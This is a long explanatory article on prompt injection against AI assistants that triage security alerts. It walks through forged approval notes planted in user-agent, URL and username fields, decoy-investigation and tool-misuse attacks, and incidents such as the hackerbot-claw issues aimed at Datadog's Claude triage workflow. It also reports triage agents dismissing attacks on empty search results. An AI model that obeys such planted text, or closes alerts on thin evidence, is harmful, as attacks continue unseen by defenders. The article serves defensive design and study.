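# Limiting what AI security assistants read: free text, prompt injection and alert triage

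## How AI assistants triage alerts and how attackers' text reaches them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. These machines record more events than the team could read, so software picks out the suspicious ones and turns each into an alert. Triage is the first judgement on an alert, when somebody decides whether to dismiss it, investigate it, or escalate it to a more senior analyst. In a growing number of SOCs, an assistant built on a large language model makes this judgement or drafts it for a human to approve.

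Language models take instructions in ordinary text, and much of the text in a security alert comes from the attacker. If an attacker puts an instruction in a web request and the request sets off an alert, the assistant will read the instruction along with the rest of the alert. Engineers can respond in four broad ways. They can keep such text away from the model, or let the model read it with filters and warning labels. They can have a second model, one without tools, read the text and pass on only answers in a fixed form. Or they can let the assistant read the text but restrict what the assistant can do. Which of these makes sense depends largely on how the alert is generated and which parts of it an outsider can write.

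### From a web request to a verdict

Suppose an attacker tries SQL injection on a company's payroll website. They use a program to request the login page with part of a database command added to the URL, hoping the site will run it. The server refuses the request and logs the time, the sender's IP address, the page requested, the refusal, the number of bytes it sent back and the browser name the program supplied.

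That line goes to the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from across the organisation. The SIEM splits the line into named fields and compares them with detection rules, which describe patterns that attacks tend to produce, such as a database command inside a web address. When a line matches, the SIEM raises an alert containing the fields from the log, the rule's number, a severity and whatever the SIEM stores about the machine. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey by the security training body SANS, found that automated SIEM alerts trigger a response at 78% of the SOCs surveyed. Only alerts from software on individual laptops and servers ranked higher, at 86%.

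*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be real compromises. Often a detection rule has matched correctly but the activity is legitimate, which an analyst can only find out by checking the local context. Wrongly closing an alert is more serious than escalating one needlessly, because the alert may never be reviewed again and the attack can continue, whereas a needless escalation only wastes an analyst's time.

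Software between the SIEM and the assistant's model then assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will process. In the simplest design tested in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), the software writes each log entry as a row of "field = value" pairs and pastes the row into the prompt. The only standing instruction is a bare statement of the model's role. The model then returns its verdict. Other designs add a search step. The log summariser in the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* keeps logs in a searchable database, fetches the excerpts most relevant to an analyst's question and puts them in the prompt. The model answers with a status of green or red and one paragraph of explanation.

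A planted log line can influence the model only if the software fetches it during the search step. The Emerging Evaluations Project recorded no successful attacks when the line stayed in the database. In triage, an attacker's text is more likely to reach the model, because the model is judging the alert and receives its fields by default.

### One alert, field by field

Here is an invented twelve-field alert for the payroll probe. The attacker has added text to the user agent, the label a browser, app or tool uses to identify itself to a website.

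| Field | Value | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule number | 40112 (database command in a web address) | Defender |
| Severity | High | Defender |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 02:14:07 UTC | Defender's clock; the attacker picks the moment |
| Source IP | 203.0.113.45 | The attacker picks the machine; the server records its address |
| Port | 443 | The attacker picks from those the defender left open |
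| Status code | 403 (refused) | Defender's server |
| Bytes | 512 | Defender's server |
| Asset | payroll-web-01 | Defender's inventory |
| User agent | A browser name and version, then a forged note saying the event is approved | Attacker |
| URL | The login page's address with part of a database command attached | Attacker |
| Attempted username | admin | Attacker |
| Earlier analyst's note | "Same source last week, looked like a routine scan" | Defender's staff or tools, who may have copied in the attacker's words |

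The first eight are structured fields. Software can check that each value is an address, a number, a timestamp or an item from a fixed list. The attacker can influence several of these fields, but only in limited ways. For example, they can choose to try connecting to port 443, but they can't use the port number field to claim that the event is approved.

The last four are free-text fields, which can hold any wording. Nothing verifies a user agent, so a program can send any label. The URL is even easier to use, as the security company LevelBlue points out, because the attacker can type the text straight into a browser's address bar. An attempted username is whatever somebody entered in the login box, whether or not such an account exists. Pandey and Bhujang's list of fields and contents that an attacker can write also includes the bodies of web requests, the domain names that a machine looks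 up, and email headers.

The earlier analyst's note can contain an attacker's text, even though it looks like the most trustworthy item in the alert because a colleague appears to have written it. Analysts paste pieces of logs into their notes, and in a SOC that already uses an assistant, the note may be the assistant's summary of a previous alert from the same attacker. The Emerging Evaluations Project warns that summaries flow onward into dashboards and escalation systems. A sentence that an attacker put in a user agent can come back later as an internal note, with nothing to mark it as the attacker's.

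### Three tasks, and the step from adviser to agent

SOCs ask these assistants to classify each alert with a label such as benign, suspicious or malicious, to summarize it so that an analyst can read it in a few seconds, and to recommend a response. A sound assistant would label the payroll alert malicious, report that the payroll server refused an SQL injection attempt from an outside address, and suggest blocking the address and looking for its other requests.

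Labels, summaries and recommendations go wrong in different ways. A false label is a definite claim that someone can check against the evidence. A summary can mislead without stating anything false, by leaving out the database command or describing it mildly. Pandey and Bhujang found that successful attacks on summaries usually worked this way in their tests, and they note that a monitor looking only for the explicit label "benign" would miss nearly all of them. A bad recommendation does more direct harm because it is advice to do nothing about a real attack.

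In these uses, the assistant only advises, taking in text and returning text. An agent is an assistant with tools. It can query the SIEM for related events, use the results to choose its next query, and in some products take action itself. Tsegai and colleagues tested agents on investigation only. They replayed four days of recorded company traffic through a live SIEM, gave each system one alert at a time from a set of 1,247, and let it search for evidence before dismissing or escalating the alert. They compared five common ways of organising such a system, from a single pass with a few searches to repeated searching with self-review. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

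Empty search results caused much of the problem. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that one search found nothing. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a second model critiques the first model's proposed verdict and a third requires stronger evidence for a dismissal than for an escalation. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to humans, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five approaches.

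So the assistant an attacker hopes to mislead may already be inclined to close alerts on little evidence. An agent also reads far more than the alert, because each search returns more log entries, and the attacker may have written parts of those too.

### How many SOCs use them

In the SANS survey of 444 practitioners, published in June 2026, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools in some form, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The survey has commercial sponsors, including the vendor Dataminr. It also found that 38% run a vendor's AI product with no customisation. A SOC in that position may not know which fields go into the prompt and probably has little say over them, which would limit what it can do about injected text.

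Most of the other numbers come from companies that sell security products. The startup Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders in Britain, Canada and the United States for its report on the second half of 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, 74% said they had deployed AI agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. Such a large increase within months deserves some caution, since Strike48 paid for the poll. A survey for Prophet Security, which sells an AI system that investigates alerts by itself, found that 40% of 250 professionals used AI in daily SOC work and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it.

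Security teams that use AI don't necessarily let it triage alerts. In an October 2025 poll of 506 people sponsored by Sumo Logic, a SIEM vendor, 96% of the security leaders said they had adopted AI or machine learning, but only 9% named incident triage as their main use of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Embrace AI, Just Not at the Scale Marketing Suggests*. Some of the others presumably use AI for triage as a secondary purpose, so the share using it for triage at all is at least 9%. The poll is also a year old, and the market has moved quickly.

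Many teams that have deployed agents don't let them act on their own. In the Strike48 poll, 47% of teams had humans carry out the actions or approve them beforehand, 23% let their agents act within defined boundaries, and 30% gave them high or full autonomy.

Respondents in Prophet Security's *One-Third of Security Alerts Go Uninvestigated as AI Adoption Grows* (2026) said that their organisations leave an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or staff, which the title rounds up to one-third. An attacker might steer an AI assistant that triages these alerts, but without the assistant nobody would look at them.

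### Instructions inside the evidence

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a language model reads as data, so that the model follows them. The attacker only has to write something that the AI system will process later, and needs no access to the system itself. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when companies were starting to connect language models to search engines and other outside sources. They demonstrated it on their own test applications and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

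An attacker's instructions can reach an assistant without its user making any mistake. Microsoft describes a summarising tool that copies the full address of a web page into its prompt, including the part after the hash sign, which browsers don't send to the server. A link can carry instructions in that part, and they enter the prompt when an analyst clicks the link and asks for a summary. Instructions hidden there wouldn't work in the payroll alert, because the server never receives that part and so can't log it, but the rest of the address does reach the server and its log.

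Developers can tell the model which part of its input is data, and this helps somewhat, but the model has no mechanism that enforces the distinction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains this by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, the database attack in the payroll example. Database developers have a proper fix for SQL injection, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. The database engine then treats the input as a value whatever it contains. A language model has no separate channel for data. The developer's instructions, the alert's fields and the forged note all become one sequence of tokens (the word fragments on which a model operates), and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence.

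Telephone networks once had the same flaw. They carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Nobody has yet found an equivalent fix for language models. Developers can train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions, mark untrusted passages, or scan for suspicious wording. David C sees all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

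This argument shows only that no guarantee exists, not that a given trick will work on a given model. Results vary a lot with the wording. Pandey and Bhujang tested an undefended classifier built on GPT-4o mini, a small older model. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions failed every time, while forged claims of authority worked on 68% of malicious events.

Security logs are an unusually good place for attackers to put instructions meant for an AI assistant. Instructions hidden in a web page or document have to wait for the assistant to fetch them, but a server's log is meant to record hostile requests, so an attacker's text reaches the assistant as part of the log. The attacker needs no password or foothold inside the network. A single request can contain both the attack and text that presents it as harmless.

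Blocking the request doesn't help either. In the payroll example, the server refused the probe but still logged the user agent. A failed Windows login also leaves a record that includes the attempted username. Of the 225 attack alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, 220 came from two rules that fire when a web server answers with a 400-type error, meaning it did not serve the request. A more blatant attack is more likely to match a rule, which sends the accompanying text to the assistant.

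### What an attacker can gain

*Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Salesforce researcher Seymour at the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists four outcomes an attacker might seek: a suppressed alert, a decoy investigation, an analysis that cannot finish, and a misused tool.

The simplest of these is a suppressed alert. The assistant takes the forged note in the user agent for a real approval, labels the payroll probe benign, and the alert closes. Attackers have begun to try similar tricks on AI defences outside the laboratory, though the known cases involve email and malware more than SIEM alerts. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails containing long harmless passages in type too small for a human to see, in one case an entire romance novel. The passages were apparently meant to make an AI filter classify the message as harmless. Sublime Security,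 which found the emails, counted a few dozen distinct cases in one week and did not see the trick succeed. Check Point had earlier described malware containing text that instructed AI tools to report it as clean.

In a decoy investigation, the attacker wants the analyst to notice the alert but get the details wrong. LevelBlue set up a case in which someone fails to log in to a Windows machine and uses the username and domain fields to ask the assistant to put a false workstation name and source address in its summary. The analyst then examines an unrelated payroll computer while the attack continues elsewhere. The log still shows the correct source address, but the assistant misreports it, so text in one field can corrupt what the analyst learns about another. With an agent, the habit that Tsegai and colleagues observed could make this worse. An agent that searches for the wrong address will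 probably find no records, and may then close the alert without being told to. This is a guess, as neither source measured the combination.

A test of a defensive technique suggests that planted text could stop an assistant's analysis. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes the test, which was run by Tracebit, a company that sells decoy credentials. Its researchers hid a short text in a decoy to trigger the safety guardrails of any AI agent attacking the network. Across 152 runs with five models, the agents completed at least one line of attack in 91% of the runs without the text and 15% of the runs with it. An attacker could use the same technique against a SOC's assistant. It may well work less often there, because an agent breaking into a network is already close to what its safety training forbids, while a triage assistant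 mostly isn't. If the assistant did stop, the alert would be delayed if the SOC sends unfinished alerts to a human, and suppressed if it lets them drop out of the queue.

The nearest demonstration of tool misuse comes from software development. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes how forged error reports led AI coding agents to run an outsider's commands. In a SOC, an attacker might use a forged note to try to get the agent to disable an account or disconnect a healthy server from the network. David C advises designers to assume that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. An assistant that can only write a verdict has no tools to misuse, so the attacker is limited to the other three outcomes.

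## The case for giving the assistant only structured data

The most direct defense against injected instructions is withholding, which means leaving the attacker's text out of the prompt. The SOC still collects the text, and analysts can still read it in the SIEM, but the software that assembles the prompt passes on only structured fields such as the source address, the time and the rule number. Because the model never receives the injected instruction, it can't follow it, regardless of how the instruction is worded or which model is used.

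A defence that lets the model read the text can't offer as much protection. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes filtering by content as a cat-and-mouse game. Attackers rephrase their instructions, split them across fields or wrap them in harmless text, and the defender has to keep deciding how much to filter before false alarms make the system unusable. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a detector forces the attacker to fool two systems instead of one but, as a heuristic, can't rule out an attack.

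Recent demonstrations against security tools make the simpler approach of giving the assistant only structured data look attractive. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes laboratory attacks, shown at DEF CON in August 2026, that used text stored by Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry to lead AI agents towards unauthorised remediation. In the Cloudflare case, the attacker's text came from a blocked request that stayed in a log. An agent that received only the log's structured fields would not have received that text.

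Withholding free text is also easy to check. An engineer can read the code that builds the prompt and see which fields go in. The result still holds when the vendor switches to a new model, whereas resistance to injection has to be measured again.

### What withholding guarantees

Write an alert as a pair (s, u), where s is the structured part and u is the free text. In the payroll alert, s is the eight structured fields and u is the other four. Let f(s, u) be the assistant's verdict. Withholding guarantees that

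f(s, u) = f(s, u′) for every u and u′.

If the structured fields stay the same, the attacker can replace the free text with any text and the verdict won't change.

Ordinary code builds the prompt from s alone, so the alerts (s, u) and (s, u′) produce identical prompts. The model's output depends only on its prompt and any random draws used to pick words. Identical prompts therefore give identical outputs, or at least identical probabilities for each output. This proof holds regardless of the model's training or capability.

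A forged approval in the user agent therefore has the same effect as an empty user agent. The assistant might still label some attacks benign, but it would have done so without the forged text too.

An assistant can satisfy the equation and still give wrong verdicts, for example by dismissing every alert. The equation also doesn't rule out the attacker's influence over s, since a different database command might match a different rule or none at all. Some fields that look structured may also carry an attacker's text, in which case the split between s and u is wrong.

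The guarantee also has to cover everything the model receives, which is harder with an agent. Suppose the software reduces the payroll alert to its eight structured fields, and the agent then searches the SIEM for other requests from the same address. If the search tool returns whole log entries, the results will include the forged note. The software therefore has to filter the output of every tool in the same way.

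Even that leaves a small gap, because an agent could search for events whose user-agent string contains a particular word. It would receive only a count, but the count depends on text that the attacker wrote. To keep the equation exact for an agent, the designer also has to limit search conditions to structured fields. The agent's first query then depends only on structured data, and so do the filtered results and each later query. The designer can still allow text searches, but the guarantee is then slightly weaker.

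### Six ways to withhold, from strict to loose

A designer can relax the rule in steps to give the model more of the evidence. The table shows how six designs handle the four free-text fields in the payroll alert. In every design, the model also receives the eight structured fields. The lengths and counts are invented.

| Design | User agent | URL | Attempted username | Earlier analyst's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
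| Allowlist of fields | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Validation against a type | "Not a known browser" | "Login page" | "admin", an existing account | Nothing |
| Features computed by code | 131 characters, mostly ordinary words, seen once | 88 characters, matches the database-command signature | 5 letters, one attempt | 49 characters |
| Opaque token | TEXT-1 | TEXT-2 | TEXT-3 | TEXT-4 |
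| Admission by author's trust level | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The full note |
| Release when an analyst asks | Nothing at first, then the full text if released | Same | Same | Same |

**An allowlist** names the fields that may enter the prompt and keeps out everything else. A list of forbidden fields is riskier because a software update can add a free-text field that isn't on the list. However, an allowlist also keeps out useful fields until somebody notices. In *Elastic AI Assistant Threshold Rule Fields kibana.alert.new_terms*, a thread on the forum of Elastic, a company that sells a SIEM, a user called Willem asked for a way to include one such field automatically. The thread describes the field as very important and used in many rules, and includes a request that Elastic add it by default.

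An allowlist checks only a field's name, so the software also needs to validate the value. If the log collector stores port numbers as text, a sentence could arrive under the name "port". The software should confirm that the port is a whole number between 0 and 65,535, that the address parses as an address and that the asset appears in the inventory. If a value fails, the model should receive the word "invalid" instead of the value.

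The same checks can extract some information from fields that normally hold free text. Software can compare the attempted username with the site's list of accounts, and the URL's path with the site's list of pages. For the payroll alert, it would report to the model that somebody tried a real account on the login page. If the attacker had typed a sentence into the username box, the model would receive only "no such account".

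A length limit is a much weaker check than a fixed list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a coding agent that receives outside documentation only as a formal description, with method names of at most 30 characters, and argue that an injection is unlikely to get through. They claim that the format leaves no room for an injection in the case of a medical chatbot whose symptom summary has no open-ended answers.

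**Computed features** describe the text without quoting it. Ordinary code measures its length and mix of characters, checks it against known attack signatures and counts how often the same text has appeared, so no language model has to read it. These features can make the forged approval evidence of an attack, because a browser label made of ordinary sentences is unusual. The attacker could write something shorter to avoid standing out, but the model wouldn't receive that text either.

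Features do weaken the guarantee. If h(u) is the description that the code computes, the verdict has the form g(s, h(u)), and the equation becomes

f(s, u) = f(s, u′) whenever h(u) = h(u′).

The attacker can now influence the verdict, but only by choosing among the possible descriptions. Suppose the code reports one of four length bands, whether the browser is recognised, and one of ten signature results. That makes 4 × 2 × 10 = 80 descriptions. Before deployment, the SOC can combine each of the 80 with the payroll alert's structured fields, run them through the assistant and check whether any turns a malicious verdict into a benign one. It couldn't do this for free text because there are far too many possible texts. It could do the same for the validated values in the previous design, as long as each comes from a short list.

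Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar limit on the attacker in their example of a hiring assistant. In one design, software ranks applications by their similarity to the job requirements, and the model never reads the applications. An applicant can still write a résumé that scores well, but can't add an instruction that marks down the other candidates.

**An opaque token** replaces the text with a meaningless label. The model can write that the request carried the user agent TEXT-1, and the analyst's screen shows the real value instead. A token gives the model less information than a set of features, but if the software reuses the same token for the same value, the model can detect that two alerts share a user agent.

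Tokens also let an agent work with text that it can't read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design, which they credit to Willison, in which a model with tools handles untrusted values as named variables. Conventional software substitutes the real value only when it calls a tool. A SOC agent could use this design to ask the SIEM for other events with the user agent TEXT-1. After substitution, the text is readable again and can be dangerous. If the interface saves the expanded summary to the case file, another assistant that later reads the file will be exposed to the attacker's text. The interface should therefore expand the token only on screen and keep the token itself in the case file.

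**Admission by author** decides what the model may read based on who or what produced each piece of data (its provenance). An outsider wrote the payroll alert's user agent, URL and username, so the software withholds them. A colleague wrote the note, so the model receives it in full. But the note may repeat the attacker's words, and in some SOCs a model writes such notes. Elastic's alert analysis workflow, which is off by default in new workspaces, uses a model and writes notes. A safer rule would give each note the trust level of the least trusted text that went into it, but the software would have to track where the note's contents came from.

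Under **release on request**, the assistant reaches a first verdict from structured data alone. An analyst who wants help with the URL can then pass it to the model. The equation holds for the first verdict but not after the analyst releases anything, so the SOC should record that verdict before then.

Human review before release is useful but unreliable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that attackers can hide instructions in characters that don't appear on screen. More careful analysts also wouldn't help if the assistant dismisses an alert based on its structured fields alone and nobody opens it, because nobody will ask for the text.

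### How context minimisation differs

In context minimisation, one of six design patterns described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the model reads the untrusted text and the software removes it afterwards. Despite its name, the pattern is therefore different from withholding. Their example is a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds instructions meant to win a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the customer's message, including the instructions, before the model writes its reply.

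The pattern mainly protects against the person typing the request. In triage, that person is usually an analyst, and the hostile text comes from a third party. A SOC could still adapt the pattern by having the model read the payroll alert's free text, write a SIEM query and then reach its verdict from the query's results with the text removed. The forged note couldn't influence the verdict directly, but it could influence the query, perhaps by directing it to an address with no records.

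The verdict would be g(s, q(s, u)), where q is the query. The model that writes q can take instructions from the text, unlike the code that computes a feature, even though the two formulas look alike. The query could also take too many forms for the SOC to test them all in advance.

The paper's medical chatbot has the same problem. The model summarises a patient's symptoms, consults a database or a doctor, and then explains the diagnosis. Deleting the patient's message before the last step still leaves the summary, which the patient may have manipulated. A stronger version also deletes the summary, which protects the explanation, but the doctor will already have worked from the manipulated summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues fix this by forcing the summary into a fixed form, which belongs with the separate-reader approach.

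Their case studies include designs that are closer to withholding, though under other names. A booking assistant can look up free slots in a calendar but can't access event descriptions, where other people might plant instructions. A database assistant writes code to process the stored data but never receives the data itself. A file assistant turns requests into a fixed set of commands, which makes it "trivially immune to prompt injections" because the model never reads the files.

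The paper describes the drawbacks of this approach. The file assistant mostly loses the flexible search that was the reason for using a language model, and the database assistant can no longer judge whether its results answer the question. None of the paper's ten case studies covers alert triage, where the second loss would be serious because an investigating agent has to decide whether to search again. A SOC agent that still receives the structured part of each result would keep some ability to judge its results, but that doesn't establish how much accuracy it would lose.

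### GitHub filters by author

The best-documented working system of this kind is GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents inside code repositories to review changes, sort bug reports and update documentation. Strangers can post in a public repository, so these agents have much the same problem as a triage assistant.

GitHub uses a method it calls integrity filtering. Software between the agent and GitHub intercepts each request for data, gives every returned item a trust level and removes items below a minimum that the repository's maintainers can set. The level depends on who wrote the item and whether the maintainers have accepted it, not on its wording.

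| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Code changes that the project has accepted into its main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Items from owners, members and collaborators, trusted bots, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Items from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Items from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Items from authors on a block list, which never reach the agent |

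The default minimum is "approved" for public repositories, and GitHub applies no policy automatically to private ones. Maintainers can raise an item to "approved" by adding a label after reading it, which resembles release on request. They can also mark an author as trusted, or use a refusal label to lower an item to "none" even if its author is trusted.

These levels are based on a formal model called decentralized information flow control, which attaches sets of tags to data and to agents. An agent can read an item only if the item's integrity tags include all the tags in the agent's minimum. The agent must also already hold every secrecy tag on the item. The component that enforces these rules compares sets of tags without interpreting the tags or the text, so an attacker can't influence it through what the text says.

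The guarantee therefore takes the same form as before, with trusted items replacing s and everything below the minimum replacing u. It depends on whether the trusted authors deserve that trust. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the system will still label the attacker's comments "approved". This matters more in a SOC, because stolen employee accounts are one of the things analysts look for.

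GitHub removes filtered items before the model receives them and logs each removal with the author, the tool call and the reason. Maintainers can review the log and change the minimum if the agent is missing something it needs. The agent receives a shorter list, with no sign that anything was removed. A SOC should be wary of copying this, because Tsegai and colleagues found that triage agents tended to dismiss attacks when a search returned no records, and an agent can't tell a filtered result from an empty one unless the software reports the difference. It would be safer to keep each log entry and replace its free-text fields with "withheld".

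GitHub's advice on choosing a minimum also shows the limits of filtering by author. It recommends "merged" or "approved" for agents that review or change code. It suggests "unapproved" for agents that triage reports from the community, and "none" for spam detection, provided that someone reviews the agent's output before it is applied. GitHub's example of automated repository maintenance lowers the default to "unapproved" so that the agent can read reports from outside contributors.

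Alert triage most resembles spam detection, because the material the assistant needs to judge comes from strangers. A filter that removed everything strangers wrote would also remove the attack. Filtering by author seems better suited to the material around an alert, such as tickets, chat messages and earlier notes.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an architecture that supplements the filter by keeping secrets away from agents, restricting their network access and checking what they write before it takes effect. Noma Security's GitLost disclosure in July 2026 suggests why these extra protections are needed. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a public issue steered a workflow that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. Aident blames the combination of untrusted input, broad reading access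 and the ability to post publicly. Its suggested settings include a minimum of "approved" and also limit the agent to one repository and one comment.

### Elastic filters by field, for privacy

Among SOC products, Elastic Security has the clearest public example of field selection. When an analyst opens a chat about an alert, the software adds the alert's data to the prompt, and the analyst can check which fields it will share. Administrators choose the defaults. Each field has two switches. The first controls whether the field goes to the model. The second replaces the field's value with a placeholder, which shows that a value exists without revealing it.

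The placeholders are a working version of the opaque token. *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Alerts* (Goldstein, 2023) describes how they work in a code change that let the assistant answer questions about many alerts at once. The server replaces values such as host names with long random identifiers and keeps a table that links each identifier to the original. The analyst can switch the display between identifiers and original values without changing what the model receives. The change applied the same field settings to every alert that the new feature fetched. This matters more now because the limit has risen from 100 alerts to 500, according to Elastic's *Triage alerts*.

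Elastic built its field-hiding feature for privacy. Its documentation gives three reasons for hiding fields: keeping personal or sensitive data from outside model providers, protecting internal data, and complying with an organisation's own data-handling policies. Prompt injection isn't among them. Elastic's guidance on the main security risks of language-model applications does address prompt injection, and its first step is to log every prompt and output, which helps detect an attack after the model has read the text.

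An administrator would hide different fields to protect privacy than to stop injection. In Goldstein's sample settings, placeholders hide host names, usernames and the cloud zone where a machine runs, but the assistant receives file names in plain text. An attacker often picks the name of a malicious file, while the defender picks the cloud zone. Someone who configured the payroll alert for privacy would probably hide the asset name "payroll-web-01" and leave the user agent readable. To stop injection, they would need to hide the user agent and could leave the asset name readable.

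An administrator could use the same switches to guard against injection by turning off the user agent, the URL and the other free-text fields. This would bring the product close to a strict allowlist. Injected text could still reach the assistant, because analysts can change the settings for an individual event before sending it, and the assistant also draws on saved knowledge that may contain text from other sources.

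Elastic does check authors for security reasons in its AI tools on GitHub. Its *Security considerations* for these tools advises developers to restrict who can trigger them through issues and comments, based on the person's relationship to the project, and to treat user-controlled text as untrusted. Elastic therefore uses provenance to protect its coding agents and field selection to protect its customers' data. A triage assistant designed to resist prompt injection could use both.

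No SOC vendor appears to have adopted withholding data from the assistant as a defence against injection and then publicly abandoned it. The nearest case is Elastic, whose newer chat system, Agent Builder, has replaced AI Assistant as the default in recent versions. Elastic's *Compare Agent Builder and AI Assistant* lists data anonymisation among the features Agent Builder does not yet support. Customers who rely on anonymisation can switch back to AI Assistant.

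This looks more like an unfinished feature than a judgement about withholding data. Elastic has also added anonymisation profiles to its general AI settings, with rules that can match whole fields, patterns of characters, or names of people and organisations. A SOC that used the old switches to keep attackers' text from the model would still need to check whether the new system applies them before migrating.

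## The case for letting the assistant read everything, with markers, filters and trained resistance

Withholding free text protects the assistant's verdict from manipulation, but it also removes some of the evidence. In the payroll alert, the database command is in the URL. An assistant that receives only the eight structured fields has to rely on the rule number, and can't check whether the rule matched a real attack or a harmless address with similar characters. Even the forged note in the user agent is useful to an assistant that recognises it as forged. Supporters of full access therefore argue that the assistant should read all of the attacker's text, because that text is the evidence and models have become good enough at treating it as data rather than instructions.

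The claim about models comes mainly from the companies that build them. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, that Opus 5 is its most robust Opus-class model against prompt injection in every setting tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar claim for Astra. Both companies sell models for agents that read email, web pages and code, and these agents would be worth less if customers had to hide outsiders' text from them.

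Datadog, a monitoring company that sells a SIEM, has built a system that supports the claim about evidence. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes this system, BewAIre, in which language models read proposed changes to the company's code, including changes from strangers, and classify each as benign or malicious. BewAIre could not classify the strangers' changes if Datadog withheld their text.

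### An attack on Datadog's triage workflow

Datadog also uses Claude to read new issues (public posts in which users report bugs or request features) and assign each one to a team. On 27 February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw opened two issues about 14 minutes apart in the repository for Datadog's main monitoring software. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. StepSecurity investigated the wider campaign and found that it targeted at least seven repositories over ten days, including some belonging to Microsoft.

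The attacker disguised one issue as a feature request and the other as a bug report. Both contained instructions for Claude to abandon its rules and write a story about the attacker. One also had instructions to put the attacker's label on every open issue, and the other to add the attacker to the file that lists who is responsible for the code. The attacker evidently knew some of the workflow's defences, because the text included orders to disregard specific instructions in Claude's prompt.

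Claude refused both times. It identified the manipulation in its outputs, and in one it wrote that it would carry on with a proper triage. Supporters of full access hope for this outcome, in which the assistant reads hostile text, reports it and continues with its job. BewAIre had a similar success that morning, when it flagged a malicious code change from the same account about half a minute after it arrived in another Datadog repository. The attacker did run commands in that repository, but through an ordinary scripting flaw that didn't involve a language model.

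Two refusals are weak evidence of how often the workflow would fail. An assistant that obeyed such text 70% of the time would refuse twice in a row about one time in eleven. Both issues also used blunt commands, which even Pandey and Bhujang's small model resisted. A forged approval written like routine office text would have been a harder test. There is also a selection effect, because a company whose assistant obeyed might never notice and so would have nothing to publish.

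Hamsen and colleagues warn that even modern models are vulnerable, and they don't treat the refusals as proof of safety. They checked that a successful injection could not have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the repository.

### Marking the attacker's text

Field tagging wraps free text in labels that mark it as untrusted data. For the payroll alert, the software would put labels before and after the user agent and add a standing instruction never to obey anything between them. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) presents this as the natural starting point for spotlighting, a family of methods that help a model distinguish outside text from its instructions. Some papers call field tagging "structured prompting", which is confusing because the model still reads every free-text field.

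The labels are themselves text in the prompt. An attacker who guesses the closing label can include it in the user agent, so that the rest of the attacker's text appears to come from the operator. Software can make guessing impractical by choosing random labels for each alert. Even then, the model can still follow instructions that appear between the labels.

Hines and colleagues also describe datamarking, which repeats a special marker throughout the outside text. The standing instruction explains what the marker means. Every part of the forged note would then be marked as outside text, so a fake closing label would achieve little.

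Google adapted the idea for email in Gemini. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), its software inserts a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. At that rate, a 131-character user agent would receive 16 markers. Google's researchers found that the method works mainly by splitting the words that trigger an injection, so they no longer form their usual tokens. They therefore expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

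The markers mostly preserved the quality of Gemini's summaries, but triage depends more on exact wording than summarising does. The markers would break up the database command in the URL as well as the forged note, so a SOC would need to test whether the assistant still recognised the command.

### Scrubbing and scanning

A keyword scrubber deletes listed phrases, such as common ways of telling a model to ignore its instructions, before the software builds the prompt. The forged note in the payroll alert would pass, because it only claims that the event is approved. Such a scrubber mostly removes the blunt commands that models already resist. Adding "approved" to the list would catch the note but also damage genuine records of approved maintenance.

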